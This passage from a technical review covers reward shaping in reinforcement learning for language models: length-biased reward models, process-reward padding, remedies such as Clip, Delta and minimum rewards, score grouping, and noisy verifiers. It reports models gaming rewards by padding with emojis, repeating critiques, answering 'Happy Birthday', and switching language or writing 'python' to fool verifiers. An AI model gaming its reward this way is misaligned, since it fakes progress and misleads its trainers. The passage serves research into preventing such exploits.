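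Changing the reward model produced better policies than clipping and length penalties did. The baseline reward model was right on 86.8% of test pairs in which people preferred the longer response, but on only 39.3% of those in which they preferred the shorter one. No increasing transformation of the reward can correct these errors, because the longer response would still score at least as high. The researchers gave the reward model two outputs and trained one to capture length and the other to be unrelated to it. They used only the second as the reward. Accuracy on pairs in which people preferred the shorter response rose to 45.4%.

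### What the variance argument explains

Fu and colleagues argue that bounded rewards stabilise the critic. Their theorem covers a discounted return $G$ made up of rewards between −1 and 1. Such a return can't exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$ in size, so

$$\mathrm{Var}(G) \le \frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Training used $\gamma = 0.999$, which makes this limit one million. The returns of an ordinary run without reward shaping would probably satisfy it too, so the theorem explains little.

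The policy receives the PAR reward only once, at the end of the response, and the earlier rewards are just small KL penalties. This gives a better limit on the variance, because a number between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 0.25. Consistent with this low variance, the critic's loss was steadier with PAR than with unshaped scores. But the same limit applies to min-max scaling and to a sigmoid without a reference, which both did worse. Low variance may be part of the explanation, but it doesn't distinguish PAR from other bounded rewards.

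Another of their theorems shows that the sigmoid has the lowest variance among rewards whose average is the preference probability. It compares PAR with, for example, a single simulated vote that gives 1 or 0. The raw score has a different average, so the theorem doesn't show that PAR is better than the raw score.

### Where the benefit shrinks

Fu and colleagues repeated the comparison with other models and algorithms, using a set of conversations in which people had chosen the more helpful response. GPT-5-nano judged the results. One of the algorithms, A2C, has a critic like PPO but no ratio clipping. The table gives win rates against the starting model near the end of training, as a fraction of 1:

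| Model | Algorithm | Unshaped score | PAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B | PPO | 0 | stable throughout |
| Llama3.1-8B | PPO | collapsed | above 0.6 |
| Gemma2-2B | A2C | 0.40 | about 0.74 |
| Llama3.1-8B | GRPO | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-4B | GRPO | 0.84 | 0.81 |

PAR helps most in runs with a critic. GRPO has no critic, and its normalisation cancels any change in the scale of the reward, so PAR can help only through the curve of its sigmoid. With Gemma2-2B, GRPO was stable with and without PAR. With Llama3.1-8B, the win rate of the GRPO run without reward shaping fell from 0.68 to 0.52 while its proxy reward kept rising. PAR made the decline smaller but did not prevent it, and DPO reached a win rate of about 0.74 on the same data.

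Qwen3-4B did slightly better without PAR under GRPO, and it improved gradually under PPO with either reward. The researchers suspect that Qwen's earlier training on reasoning made it less sensitive to the shape of the reward. Llama3.1-8B remained stable under A2C with both rewards, so a critic doesn't always cause a collapse.

These win rates depend on AI judges, which could share some of the reward model's preferences. Two of the researchers judged 200 comparisons from a PAR run themselves. They put the win rate at 70.0% and 71.5%, close to GPT-5-nano's 68.5%, though they agreed with each other on only 78% of the comparisons. This check supports PAR's overall win rate but doesn't compare PAR with another reward. The experiments also have no clean-reward run, so they can't show how much of the training gap PAR closes.

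PAR only slightly improved the best checkpoint (the best saved version of the model from a run). The near-zero win rates in the main table therefore overstate PAR's advantage for an engineer who tests the model regularly and stops in time. PAR mainly makes it less important to stop at the right time. In a longer test with two passes through the data, the win rates of min-max scaling and of the averaged reward models fell during the second pass, while PAR's stayed high. PAR's reward also levelled off during this period, which engineers can take as a sign that they can stop. Fu and colleagues still expect reward hacking if training goes on long enough.

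One reason to expect this is that the preference probabilities matched the judge's win rates fairly well only up to about 0.8, which corresponds to a centred reward of just 1.4 points. Above that, higher probabilities no longer predicted better responses. PAR's reward can still rise by up to 0.2 in this range, so training can still reinforce exploiting the reward model's errors there, though less strongly.

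## Limits on rewards that add up over many steps

A chatbot trained from human preferences usually gets one score per response, so a limit on the score also limits the total. An agent that gets a reward at every step can still build up a large total from small rewards. As in the Atari games, rewards of at most 1 per step can add up to 100 with a discount factor of 0.99. If finishing a task earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, an agent that could finish right away would still do better in an endless loop that gives 0.02 per step, because the loop's discounted rewards add up to 2. If the finish is 50 steps away, its discounted value is only 0.61, and a loop that gives 0.007 per step is better.

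Reward clipping can even create this problem, because it can make finishing worth no more than one small target, just as it made a ghost worth no more than a pellet in Ms. Pac-Man.

### The boat race

The best-known case is a boat that circles a lagoon instead of racing. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on the game CoastRunners with the game score as its reward. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The agent timed its circles to hit three targets just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but on average it scored 20% more than human players.

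No single reward was too large here. Even if the researchers had clipped the points for each target, the agent could still have collected them on every lap.

DeepMind (2020) treats the points as a shaping reward, an extra reward meant to guide the agent towards its goal. Such rewards can change which policy is best unless they are potential-based. A potential-based reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ is $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, where $\Phi$ assigns a value to every state. Without discounting, these rewards sum to zero whenever the agent returns to the state it started from, so it gains no shaping reward by going in circles.

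### Process reward models and needless steps

Language models can accumulate reward in a similar way when they train on a process reward model, which scores each step of a worked solution. The training objective is then the sum of the step scores (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*).

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) studied how this sum affects a model learning maths in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. (This is a different Gao from the one who measured over-optimisation of whole-response reward models.) To label a step for their process reward model, they had another language model try to complete the solution eight times from that point. They labelled the step correct if any attempt reached the right answer. A needless step rarely prevents the model from reaching the right answer, so this method will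 usually label it correct.

Suppose a solution has five steps that each score 0.9, for a total reward of 4.5. If the model pads it to twenty steps with the same score, the total rises to 18. Gao and colleagues also gave a reward of 5 for a correct final answer, but a correct five-step solution would total 9.5, far less than the 18 for a padded wrong one.

Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model trained with PPO on this combined reward, learned to write many short steps that contributed nothing, some of them a single word or an emoji. In one response, the process reward model gave the real steps scores between 0.93 and 0.98 and the meaningless steps shown only 0.12 to 0.20. The return still came to 146.42, because any positive score adds to the total, however low it is.

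### Clip and Delta

Gao and colleagues propose two remedies. Let $p_k$ be the process reward model's score for step $k$ of a solution with $K$ steps. The Clip method subtracts a threshold $\eta$ and caps the result at zero:

$$r_k = \min(p_k - \eta,\ 0).$$

With $\eta = 0.8$, every step in the example gets a reward of 0, so both solutions total 0. A meaningless step with a score of 0.15 gets a reward of $-0.65$. The subtraction is necessary because capping the scores at 0.8 without it would still give a total reward of 4 for five steps and 16 for twenty.

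The threshold $\eta$ needs to be chosen carefully. At $\eta = 0.95$, each step in the example lowers the total reward by 0.05, even if the step is necessary. The total can't rise above 0, but it can keep falling as a solution gets longer.

The Delta method pays the difference between neighbouring scores:

$$r_k = \begin{cases} p_k - p_{k+1} & \text{if } k < K-1,\\ p_{K-1} & \text{if } k = K-1,\\ 0 & \text{if } k = K. \end{cases}$$

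The last step gets no process reward because the correctness reward already covers it. For scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.7, the rewards are 0.1, 0.2, −0.3, 0.9 and 0. They add up to 0.9, the score of the first step, because the later scores cancel. In the padding example, both solutions earn 0.9.

Delta stops the scores from accumulating, but each step's own score still matters because PPO credits a step only with the rewards from that step onwards. For step $k$, these add up to $p_k$ plus the correctness reward. Delta doesn't lower the score of a needless step, so one that scores 0.98 can still earn a higher expected total than a difficult but necessary step that scores 0.70. With a correctness reward of 5, this happens if choosing the needless step lowers the chance of a correct answer by less than 5.6 percentage points.

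Limiting the total is also not enough. Averaging the step scores limits the total to 1, but a model can still raise the average by repeating its best step. When Gao and colleagues repeated the last sentence of a solution often enough, the result had a higher average score than the original. Subtracting a penalty for each step had the same flaw. *rePIRL* (2026) still uses the average instead of the sum when training its process reward model, to reduce reward hacking.

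### What the process reward added

Gao and colleagues then trained the same model on several combinations of rewards. The table gives the percentage of problems it solved on the MATH test set, either by always choosing the most likely token (greedy) or by sampling:

| Reward | Greedy | Sampled |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.90 | 16.79 |
| Correctness only | 30.58 | 27.05 |
| Correctness and a whole-solution reward model | 30.57 | 27.12 |
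| Correctness and raw process scores, after one pass through the data | 11.16 | 14.68 |
| Correctness and Clip | 30.30 | 28.40 |
| Correctness and Delta | 30.68 | 27.96 |
| Correctness, Clip and Delta | 31.44 | 28.20 |

Training on the raw process scores left the model worse than before. Normalising the scores only delayed the damage, and greedy accuracy fell from 29.66% after two passes to 12.36% after five. Clip and Delta prevented the collapse, but the process reward added little benefit beyond the correctness reward.

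The same was true across six models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. Adding the process reward with both remedies changed greedy accuracy by between −0.42 and 0.86 points, with an average gain of 0.36. These differences could be luck, because the test set has 5,000 problems and each accuracy therefore has a standard error of about 0.6 points. Sampled accuracy rose for every model, by 1.24 points on average, which is better evidence of a small benefit. The chance of at least one correct answer in 16 attempts changed by less than half a point, so the process reward seems mainly to have made the models more reliable on problems they could already solve.

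### The minimum instead of the sum

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, judge a solution by its worst step. If step $w$ has the lowest score, the return from step $t$ is

$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(p_t,\dots,p_K) & \text{if } t \le w,\\ 0 & \text{if } t > w. \end{cases}$$

Both solutions in the padding example now earn 0.9. The return stays within the range of a single score regardless of the number of steps, and an extra step cannot raise the minimum.

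To avoid rewriting the training code, they multiply each score by a weight and then add up the results as usual:

$$r_k = \frac{e^{-p_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{-p_j/T}}\;p_k.$$

With a small $T$, nearly all the weight goes to the worst step. For example, with $T = 0.1$, the value they used, a solution with one step at 0.3 and four at 0.9 earns 0.306. Adding fifteen more steps at 0.9 raises this only to 0.327, whereas the plain sum would rise from 3.9 to 17.4.

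One of their examples shows another problem with summing rewards. In a nine-step solution, the first three steps only planned the work and several later ones were wrong. The first step's return was 2.54 under the sum, compared with −0.14 under the minimum. Training with the sum therefore made such planning more likely, and the model learned to plan without solving anything.

Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 8,000 maths problems. The runs that summed the rewards over steps collapsed at training step 25, and by training step 80 their average accuracy on five benchmarks had fallen from 39.5% before training to around 30%. When the runs used the minimum reward instead, the best checkpoint trained on process rewards alone reached 49.3%, compared with 48.3% for a correctness reward alone, and using the minimum took about 30% as many training steps to reach the same accuracy.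 Adding correctness rewards for a tenth of the problems raised the average to 53.3%.

The 5-point lead over correctness alone is less impressive than it looks, because 4.5 of those points come from AMC23, a benchmark with only 40 problems. The lead was smaller on the other two trained models, at 3.8 and 2.7 points.

The model can also exploit the minimum, because leaving out steps can raise it. At training step 270 of the run without correctness rewards, the process reward rose while accuracy fell sharply. The model had started to answer with "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or with nothing at all. The process reward model scores each step from only the text up to that point, so it scores such a step highly even though no solution follows. Adding correctness rewards on a tenth of the problems prevented this.

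They did not prevent every failure. In a run with doubled process rewards, the verifier began marking some long, repetitive responses as correct at step 361, and training collapsed by step 365.

### Conditional process rewards

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, train a model to estimate $h_t$, the probability that step $t$ ruins the solution given that all earlier steps were sound. The reward is $\log(1-h_t)$. The sum over all steps is

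$$\sum_{t=1}^{K}\log(1-h_t) = \log\prod_{t=1}^{K}(1-h_t),$$

which is the logarithm of the estimated probability that the whole solution is right. The reward is potential-based, with this log probability as the potential. A harmless needless step has $h_t = 0$ and earns nothing, and a risky one lowers the total. Splitting a step doesn't help either. Two steps with a 90% chance of being sound earn exactly as much as one with an 81% chance.

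The next table compares the rules on the padding example, leaving out the correctness reward. For the conditional reward, it treats 0.9 as the chance that each step is sound.

| Rule | Five steps | Twenty steps |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 4.5 | 18 |
| Sum of scores capped at 0.8 | 4 | 16 |
| Clip with a threshold of 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Delta | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Minimum | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Conditional | −0.53 | −2.11 |

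Zhang and colleagues measured repetition as the share of word pairs or triples in a response that repeat earlier ones, using whichever share was higher. With an ordinary process reward model, this share rose almost to 1 during training, the reward shot up and accuracy fell. With the conditional reward, training remained stable. These are the average accuracies of Qwen2.5-Math-7B over their six maths benchmarks, calculated from the individual results:

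| Reward | Without correctness reward | With correctness reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 43.7 |
| Ordinary process reward | 36.9 | – |
| Minimum | 42.2 | 46.7 |
| Conditional | 48.5 | 49.7 |

The conditional reward alone did better than the correctness reward alone. Part of this lead comes from AIME24, where the conditional run solved 13 of 30 problems and the correctness run solved 9. A run with both rewards solved 10, so differences of a few problems may not mean much.

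The researchers also tried $1-h_t$ without the logarithm. This keeps each reward between 0 and 1, but accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark was 71.4%, compared with 77.8% with the logarithm. In Li and colleagues' digit experiments, by contrast, the linear reward beat the logarithm. Those experiments gave a single reward at the end, whereas here there are many rewards, and the logarithm makes their sum correspond to a single probability.

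The responses got shorter, however, so padding doesn't explain the poor result. Four of the six accuracies are identical to those of another variant, which used the logarithm of ordinary process scores. This could be a copying error. That variant's rewards also could never exceed zero, and its responses also became very short. If every step lowers the total reward and the total doesn't correspond to a meaningful probability, a model can get a higher reward by writing fewer steps.

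### Length and repetition in work from 2026

*ExpRL* (Xiang, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) rewards progress in a way that resembles Delta. A language model compares each partial solution with a reference solution and gives it a score $s_t$ between 0 and 1. Each segment after the first gets an advantage of $s_t - s_{t-1}$, so a segment that repeats old work gets 0, whereas under Delta a repeated step still gets credit for its own score. The first segment gets $s_1 - s_T$, where $s_T$ is the score of the full solution, so the advantages add up to zero. Responses that exceed the length limit get a reward of 0, because otherwise the policy could gain by writing overly long ones.

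Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cliff*, tested directly whether credit for correct steps makes answers longer. A stronger model finds the first mistake in each wrong answer, and the tokens before it get a better advantage than the tokens after it. A setting $\lambda$ controls how much extra credit they get. With $\lambda = 1$, they get as much as the tokens of a correct answer. These are the results for a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters:

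| Training | Average accuracy | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 61.68 | 1,279 |
| $\lambda = 0$ | 65.66 | 1,506 |
| $\lambda = 0.5$ | 64.67 | 1,481 |
| $\lambda = 1$ | 63.98 | 1,959 |

Compared with no extra credit, full credit made answers 30% longer and lowered accuracy by 1.7 points. If each token before the mistake has a positive advantage, the model can increase the total advantage by writing more of them. Han and colleagues show that this incentive disappears if $\lambda A \le b$, where $A$ is GRPO's advantage for a correct answer and $b$ is the average they subtract from all token advantages. In their runs $b$ was about 0.05, so $\lambda$ would have to be close to zero.

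Other researchers penalise repetition explicitly. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports that models often repeat early steps known to earn partial credit. Its reward subtracts 0.3 if a response repeats the same steps without reaching the correct answer. A correct final answer replaces the process score with 1, so partial credit can't add to the reward for a correct answer.

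A limit on the total reward doesn't stop a model from repeating itself if repetition raises the score. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model learned to write critiques and received a process reward based on how well they matched human ones. Late in training, it kept repeating the same critique. Its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell, so the researchers told the judge to check for repeated arguments first. *Monitorable Chart Reasoning Agents via Verifiable Process Rewards* (2026) describes a length reward capped at 1. Some models padded their responses with blank lines or identical steps, and training could collapse. The researchers then gave half the reward at 100 tokens and the rest at a higher threshold, so that responses would lengthen gradually.

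Rewards that are not summed over steps can still fail. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained small models on process rewards alone, using either the last step's score or the minimum score over all steps. The rewards rose above 0.9 out of 1, while accuracy on competition problems stayed below 4%. Models trained on the last step's score wrote elaborate but flawed reasoning, while those trained on the minimum wrote very little, which left few places for a mistake.

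## Coarse scores and pass/fail rewards

Limiting the size of a reward keeps the small differences between scores, and a policy can learn from those too. Rounding the scores to a few grades can remove these differences.

### Different scores for equally good answers

Many prompts have several equally good answers. Hsieh Su-wei and Barbora Strýcová won the women's doubles at Wimbledon in 2019, so either name correctly answers the earlier question about a winner that year. The reward model gave Hsieh −8.2 and Strýcová −1.7. Viswanathan and colleagues call this difference in scores between equally good answers oversensitivity.

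Suppose the true quality $u$ of a response can take only a few whole-number levels, and we count scores within $\varepsilon$ of each other as tied. Viswanathan and colleagues then define two measures:

$$D = \Pr\big(r(a) > r(b) + \varepsilon \mid u(a) > u(b)\big), \qquad S = \Pr\big(|r(a) - r(b)| \le \varepsilon \mid u(a) = u(b)\big).$$

Discriminative ability, $D$, is the chance that the better of two responses clearly outscores the worse one. Specificity, $S$, is the chance that two equally good responses tie. On the Wimbledon question, with a tolerance of 3 points, the reward model's $D$ is 83% but its $S$ is only 25%. Reward model benchmarks mostly measure discriminative ability, so a badly oversensitive model can still rank near the top.

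### Why raw scores reach at most 5/6

Take two levels of quality whose average scores lie a distance $s$ apart, and let each response's error be equally likely to fall anywhere between $-s/2$ and $s/2$. The two ranges of scores touch but never overlap, so a good response always outscores a bad one. If we measure $\varepsilon$ as a fraction of $s$, then

$$D = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\varepsilon^2, \qquad S = \varepsilon(2 - \varepsilon).$$

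With no tolerance, $D$ is 1 and $S$ is 0, so their average is 1/2. A larger tolerance makes equally good responses tie more often, but it also creates ties between good and bad ones. The average is $\tfrac{1}{2} + \varepsilon - \tfrac{3}{4}\varepsilon^2$, which peaks at 5/6 when $\varepsilon = 2/3$. Rounding scores to 1 or 0 at a threshold halfway between the levels brings both measures to 1, because every good response scores above the threshold and every bad one below it.

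The perfect result requires errors too small to put a bad response above a good one. The Wimbledon scores don't meet this condition. Robert Farah, a winner, scored slightly below Jack Sock, who didn't win, so any threshold that passes Farah also passes Sock. Viswanathan and colleagues prove that a well-placed threshold still beats the raw score if the errors are Gaussian and have the same spread at both levels, although it then misjudges some responses.

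The threshold must also be in the right place for each prompt. If it falls in the middle of the scores for one quality level, half of all pairs of responses at that level get different rewards even though they are equally good. The pass/fail reward makes that difference as large as the one between a good response and a bad one.

### Finding the grades with dropout

In practice nobody knows where the thresholds belong, so Viswanathan and colleagues estimate the grades from the scores. They run the reward model four times on each response and randomly switch off 2% of its internal values each time. This technique, called Monte Carlo dropout, produces slightly different scores, whose spread serves as an estimate of the model's uncertainty. For two responses with scores $\mu_i$ and $\mu_j$ and spreads $\sigma_i$ and $\sigma_j$, the estimated chance that the scores really lie within $\Delta$ of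 each other is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta - (\mu_i - \mu_j)}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2 + \sigma_j^2}}\right) - \Phi\!\left(\frac{-\Delta - (\mu_i - \mu_j)}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2 + \sigma_j^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution of a standard Gaussian. A clustering algorithm then groups the responses so that every pair within a group exceeds a cut-off probability $p^*$. The lowest group gets the lowest reward, the next group gets one more, and so on.

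For the reward model in the Wimbledon example, the researchers used $\Delta = 10$ and $p^* = 0.8$. If both spreads are 2, the probability for Strýcová and Hsieh is 0.89, so they can share a grade. The probability for Strýcová and Juan Sebastián Cabal, who won the men's doubles and scored −15.4, is 0.10, so they can't.

Oddly, the formula makes finer distinctions when the reward model is less certain. If the spreads were 5 instead of 2, the probability for Strýcová and Hsieh would drop to 0.68 and they would get different grades. With any cut-off above one half, more uncertainty never causes two responses to share a grade. The fixed distance $\Delta$ therefore probably determines most of the grouping, which would also explain why taking more dropout samples didn't improve the results.

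### Three sets of experiments with grouped scores

Viswanathan and colleagues first tested the method without training a policy, on the part of the RewardBench 2 benchmark whose prompts can have several correct answers. They chose $\Delta$ and $p^*$ for each reward model on 13 handwritten prompts. The table gives both measures in per cent:

| Reward model | $D$, raw | $D$, grouped | $S$, raw | $S$, grouped |
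|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2 | 97.4 | 42.4 | 52.5 |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1 | 96.0 | 45.2 | 50.4 |
| GRM | 97.0 | 82.6 | 41.4 | 78.5 |
| ArmoRM | 93.3 | 85.4 | 35.4 | 56.0 |

Grouping raised the average of the two measures for every model, by 1.5 to 11.4 points. A threshold at the median score lowered the average for every model, presumably because it passes about half of the responses regardless of how many are correct. Clipping the most extreme 20% of scores raised the average slightly for Skywork V1 and lowered it for the other three models.

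The next experiment used a reward model with a deliberate flaw. In most of its training pairs, the preferred response was the one that followed the instructions, but in 10% or 20% of pairs, the two responses were equally correct and the preferred one used hedging words such as "possibly". With 20% hedging pairs, policies trained on the raw scores got better at the task and then worse. After 32 steps, one of these policies answered a riddle with "a Casino possibly a nightclub or a bar", and it hedged more as training went on. Policies trained on grouped scores hedged less and kept their accuracy.

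Clipping worked well with 10% hedging pairs but did very badly with 20%. Viswanathan and colleagues suspect that it sacrificed the main goal. Clipping flattens the best and worst scores, where differences in correctness are probably largest, but doesn't change the middle of the scale, where a little hedging can still change which response scores higher. Grouping scores does roughly the reverse, removing small differences and keeping large ones.

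Finally, they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO on each of the four real reward models, with a weak and a strong KL penalty, and tested it on maths and instruction following. Grouping the scores gave better results by more than a standard deviation in 10 of the 24 comparisons, and the researchers count the other 14 as ties. With GRM and the weak penalty, accuracy on MATH was 45.9% with grouped scores and 39.5% with raw ones, both below the model's 47.2% before training. The definition of a tie is generous, since it includes a case (Skywork V2 with the strong penalty) where grouping lowered the average from 51.6% to 33.4%. That counts as a tie because one of the three runs failed and the spread was 28 points. Grouping made training about 15% slower.

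### Random flips in a pass/fail verifier

A pass/fail verifier gives the coarsest possible reward, either 0 or 1. Clipping the reward to that range changes nothing, and the verifier can only err by passing a wrong answer or failing a correct one.

Let $c$ be 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. The true-positive rate, TPR, is the share of correct responses that pass, and the false-positive rate, FPR, is the share of wrong responses that pass. If errors depend on nothing except correctness, the expected reward is

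$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid c] = \mathrm{FPR} + (\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR})\,c.$$

Setting $c = 1$ gives TPR, and $c = 0$ gives FPR. The baseline removes the constant FPR, so only the difference $J = \mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR}$ affects the policy. If 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones pass, $J$ is 0.7, and the expected update (without GRPO's division by the standard deviation) is 70% of what it would be with an error-free verifier. At $J = 0$ the verdicts contain no information about correctness. The update points the wrong way only if wrong answers pass more often than correct ones.

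Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) show in *Rate or Fate?* that GRPO's division by $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the noisy rewards, makes the gap between the average advantage of correct and wrong responses $J/\sigma$. They conclude that noise with a positive $J$ changes the speed of learning but not where it ends. But with a KL penalty, noise that weakens the push from the reward also lowers the final accuracy, no matter how long training lasts, because training stops where that push balances the pull towards the reference model.

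### Correcting for known flip rates

If we know how often the verifier errs, we can undo the bias. Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, replace each reward with a corrected one. (This is a different Wang from the one behind the log-sigmoid transformation.) For pass/fail rewards, their formula becomes

$$\hat r = \frac{r - \mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR}}.$$

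With the rates above, a pass is worth $0.8/0.7 = 1.14$ and a fail is worth $-0.2/0.7 = -0.29$. A correct answer averages $0.9 \times 1.14 - 0.1 \times 0.29 = 1$ and a wrong one averages $0.2 \times 1.14 - 0.8 \times 0.29 = 0$, which are the intended values.

Correcting the reward multiplies its variance by $1/J^2$, which is about 2 for $J = 0.7$ and 100 for $J = 0.1$. The corrected reward can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. With a TPR of 0.55 and an FPR of 0.45, a pass is worth 5.5 and a fail −4.5. Wang and colleagues prove that Q-learning, a method that learns action values, still finds the best policy with corrected rewards, but their upper bound on the number of samples it needs also grows with $1/J^2$.

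For a language model that gets one verdict per answer, the correction subtracts one constant and divides by another, so if the flip rates are the same for all questions, it only has the effect of a larger step size. *Noise-corrected GRPO* shows that applying the correction after the normalisation makes the expected update exactly right for Dr. GRPO and approximately right for GRPO. The correction can still matter if error rates differ between questions or if the reward is weighed against a KL penalty.

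In tasks with many steps, the constant matters too. In the game CartPole, an agent earns 1 for every step on which it keeps a pole upright. If noise turns 70% of these rewards into −1, a step is worth −0.4 on average, so the agent earns more reward by dropping the pole early. This can happen even when $J$ is positive. At a noise rate of 0.7, Wang and colleagues' DQN agent scored 17 out of 200 with the noisy rewards and 186 with the corrected ones.

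When the flip rates are unknown, their method estimates them by taking a majority vote over repeated rewards for the same state and action. This works only if the true reward for that state and action is always the same and the errors are random. If the verifier makes the same mistake every time, the majority vote will be wrong too.

### How much random noise training tolerates

Rad and colleagues tested their theory by training Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter language model, with GRPO on about 10,000 Python problems. They ran unit tests on each program and then flipped verdicts at random. The model solved 12.8% of the validation problems before training. These are the results after two passes through the data, averaged over five runs:

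| TPR | FPR | $J$ | Problems solved | Training gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% | – |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 18.6% | 2.2 points |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 16.0% | 4.8 points |
| 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 14.6% | 6.2 points |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% | 7.4 points |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.16% | 20.6 points |

The direction of learning changes at $J = 0$, as the theory predicts. The runs are too short to show whether the noisy ones would catch up.

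The two runs with $J = 0.3$ suggest that false positives do more harm than false negatives, and the formula $J/\sigma$ explains why, at least for a weak model. If 12.8% of the model's answers are correct, it should start learning at 52% of the clean speed when the verifier rejects 70% of correct answers, but at only 23% when the verifier accepts 70% of wrong ones. In the second case, most passes go to wrong answers, so the rewards vary a lot for reasons unrelated to correctness. For a model that is right 87% of the time, the formula predicts the reverse, so the greater harm from false positives may depend more on the problems being hard than on the verifier.

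The formula is only a rough guide. It also predicts 52% for the run with $J = 0.7$, but that run kept 73% of the clean run's improvement, while the run with many false negatives kept 40%. One reason may be that the formula ignores group size. If only 3.8% of responses pass, about 73% of groups of eight contain no pass, and the model learns nothing from them.

A larger model tolerated more noise in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026). Qwen3-8B trained on 374 short Python problems, each with three unit tests, and its reward was the share of tests it passed. In the main experiment, the researchers sometimes flipped every test result for all 16 responses to a problem at once. The table gives the average validation score near the end of training, where the untrained model scored 0.487:

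| Groups flipped | Score | Training gap in points | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.890 | – | – |
| 10% | 0.884 | 0.6 | −1.8 to 3.0 |
| 20% | 0.884 | 0.6 | −1.8 to 2.9 |
| 30% | 0.870 | 2.0 | −0.2 to 4.2 |
| 40% | 0.806 | 8.4 | 3.8 to 13.1 |
| 50% | 0.355 | 53.5 | −0.3 to 107.3 |

At rates up to 20%, the loss is too small to distinguish from zero. However, the intervals include losses of almost 3 points, or more than 4 at the 5% rate, which had only three runs. They also don't include the uncertainty from having only 90 validation problems.

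Flipping a whole group is a mild kind of noise. It reverses every advantage in the group, so the group's ranking is either right or exactly backwards, and at a flip rate of $p$ the average advantage is $1 - 2p$ times the clean one. Flipping individual responses does more damage. The best score was 0.900 without noise. At a flip rate of 10%, it was 0.891 when flipping whole groups, 0.864 when flipping individual responses, and 0.854 when flipping individual test results.

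The difference probably comes partly from problems the model has already mastered. If all 16 responses are correct, a clean verifier gives them equal rewards and GRPO makes no update. Flipping all 16 rewards keeps them equal, but flipping only one gives that response an advantage of −3.9, although it is as good as the others. If each reward has a 10% chance of being flipped, about four out of five such groups contain at least one flip.

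Plesner and colleagues also replaced the unit tests with language models that predicted whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the best score was 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked at 0.704, then fell while the judge's rewards kept rising. Both judges passed more than 90% of the correct results, but the smaller one also passed more wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi cite the study for the advice to prioritize avoiding false positives. In the revised version, however, Plesner and colleagues explicitly do not draw that lesson, because each judge assessed a different policy's programs and each run used a single seed.

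### Where the results conflict

Gupta and Joshi's synthesis also includes much worse results. Zhu and Kang found that noisy data is "destructive", and Lv and colleagues saw Llama-3.1-8B collapse when they flipped the rewards for 30% of questions. The earlier example, in which Qwen2.5-7B lost less than 4 points at 40%, comes from the same study by Lv and colleagues.

Gupta and Joshi attribute most of the disagreement to the kind of noise. Zhu and Kang replaced correct reference answers with wrong answers that the model itself had given, rather than flipping verdicts at random. The reward therefore reinforces a mistake the model already tends to make, each time the question comes up. Accuracy over five maths benchmarks fell by 1.5 points with 10% wrong labels and by 9.8 points with 100%. A correction for known error rates didn't help, even with the true rates, because it assumes that errors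 depend only on whether the answer is correct.

This explanation doesn't account for Llama's collapse, because those flips were random and a 30% rate leaves $J$ at 0.4. The model being trained evidently matters too.

Real verifiers also make errors that a policy can't exploit. In one audit that Gupta and Joshi review, 38.5% of 226,000 responses that a rule-based maths checker had rejected were correct, mostly because of differences in language, format or notation. Repairing such rejections raised accuracy after training from 51.8% to 54.5%. In another study, incomplete unit tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points without affecting accuracy on held-out problems, and passes for wrong solutions didn't become more common during training.

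### False positives that the policy can learn

The analysis of random flips does not hold when errors depend on what the response contains. In the arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, one verifier accepted every correct answer and any answer containing "python". Its TPR was therefore 1 and $J$ could not be negative, but training still collapsed. With this verifier, a model that solves a fifth of the problems earns an average reward of 0.2 by trying to solve them and 1 by writing "python".

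The algebra can also underestimate learning. Another verifier failed every answer written in English, so at first it rejected nearly all correct answers and $J$ was close to 0. The models still learned the task after a delay. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo added repetitive English words that made the language detector misclassify its answers.

To predict which triggers do harm, Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a phrase $t$ as

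$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y),$$

where $S_t$ is the set of responses containing the phrase and $A^*$ is the advantage an error-free verifier would give. If 20% of all responses are correct but only 5% of those containing some phrase are, its conditional advantage is $(0.05 - 0.2)/0.4 \approx -0.38$. They trained models with many different three-token phrases as triggers:

| Trigger phrase | Negative conditional advantage | Positive conditional advantage |
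|---|---|---|
| Common before training | Collapse | Plateau |
| Rare before training | Phrase dies out, little harm | Phrase spreads, plateau |

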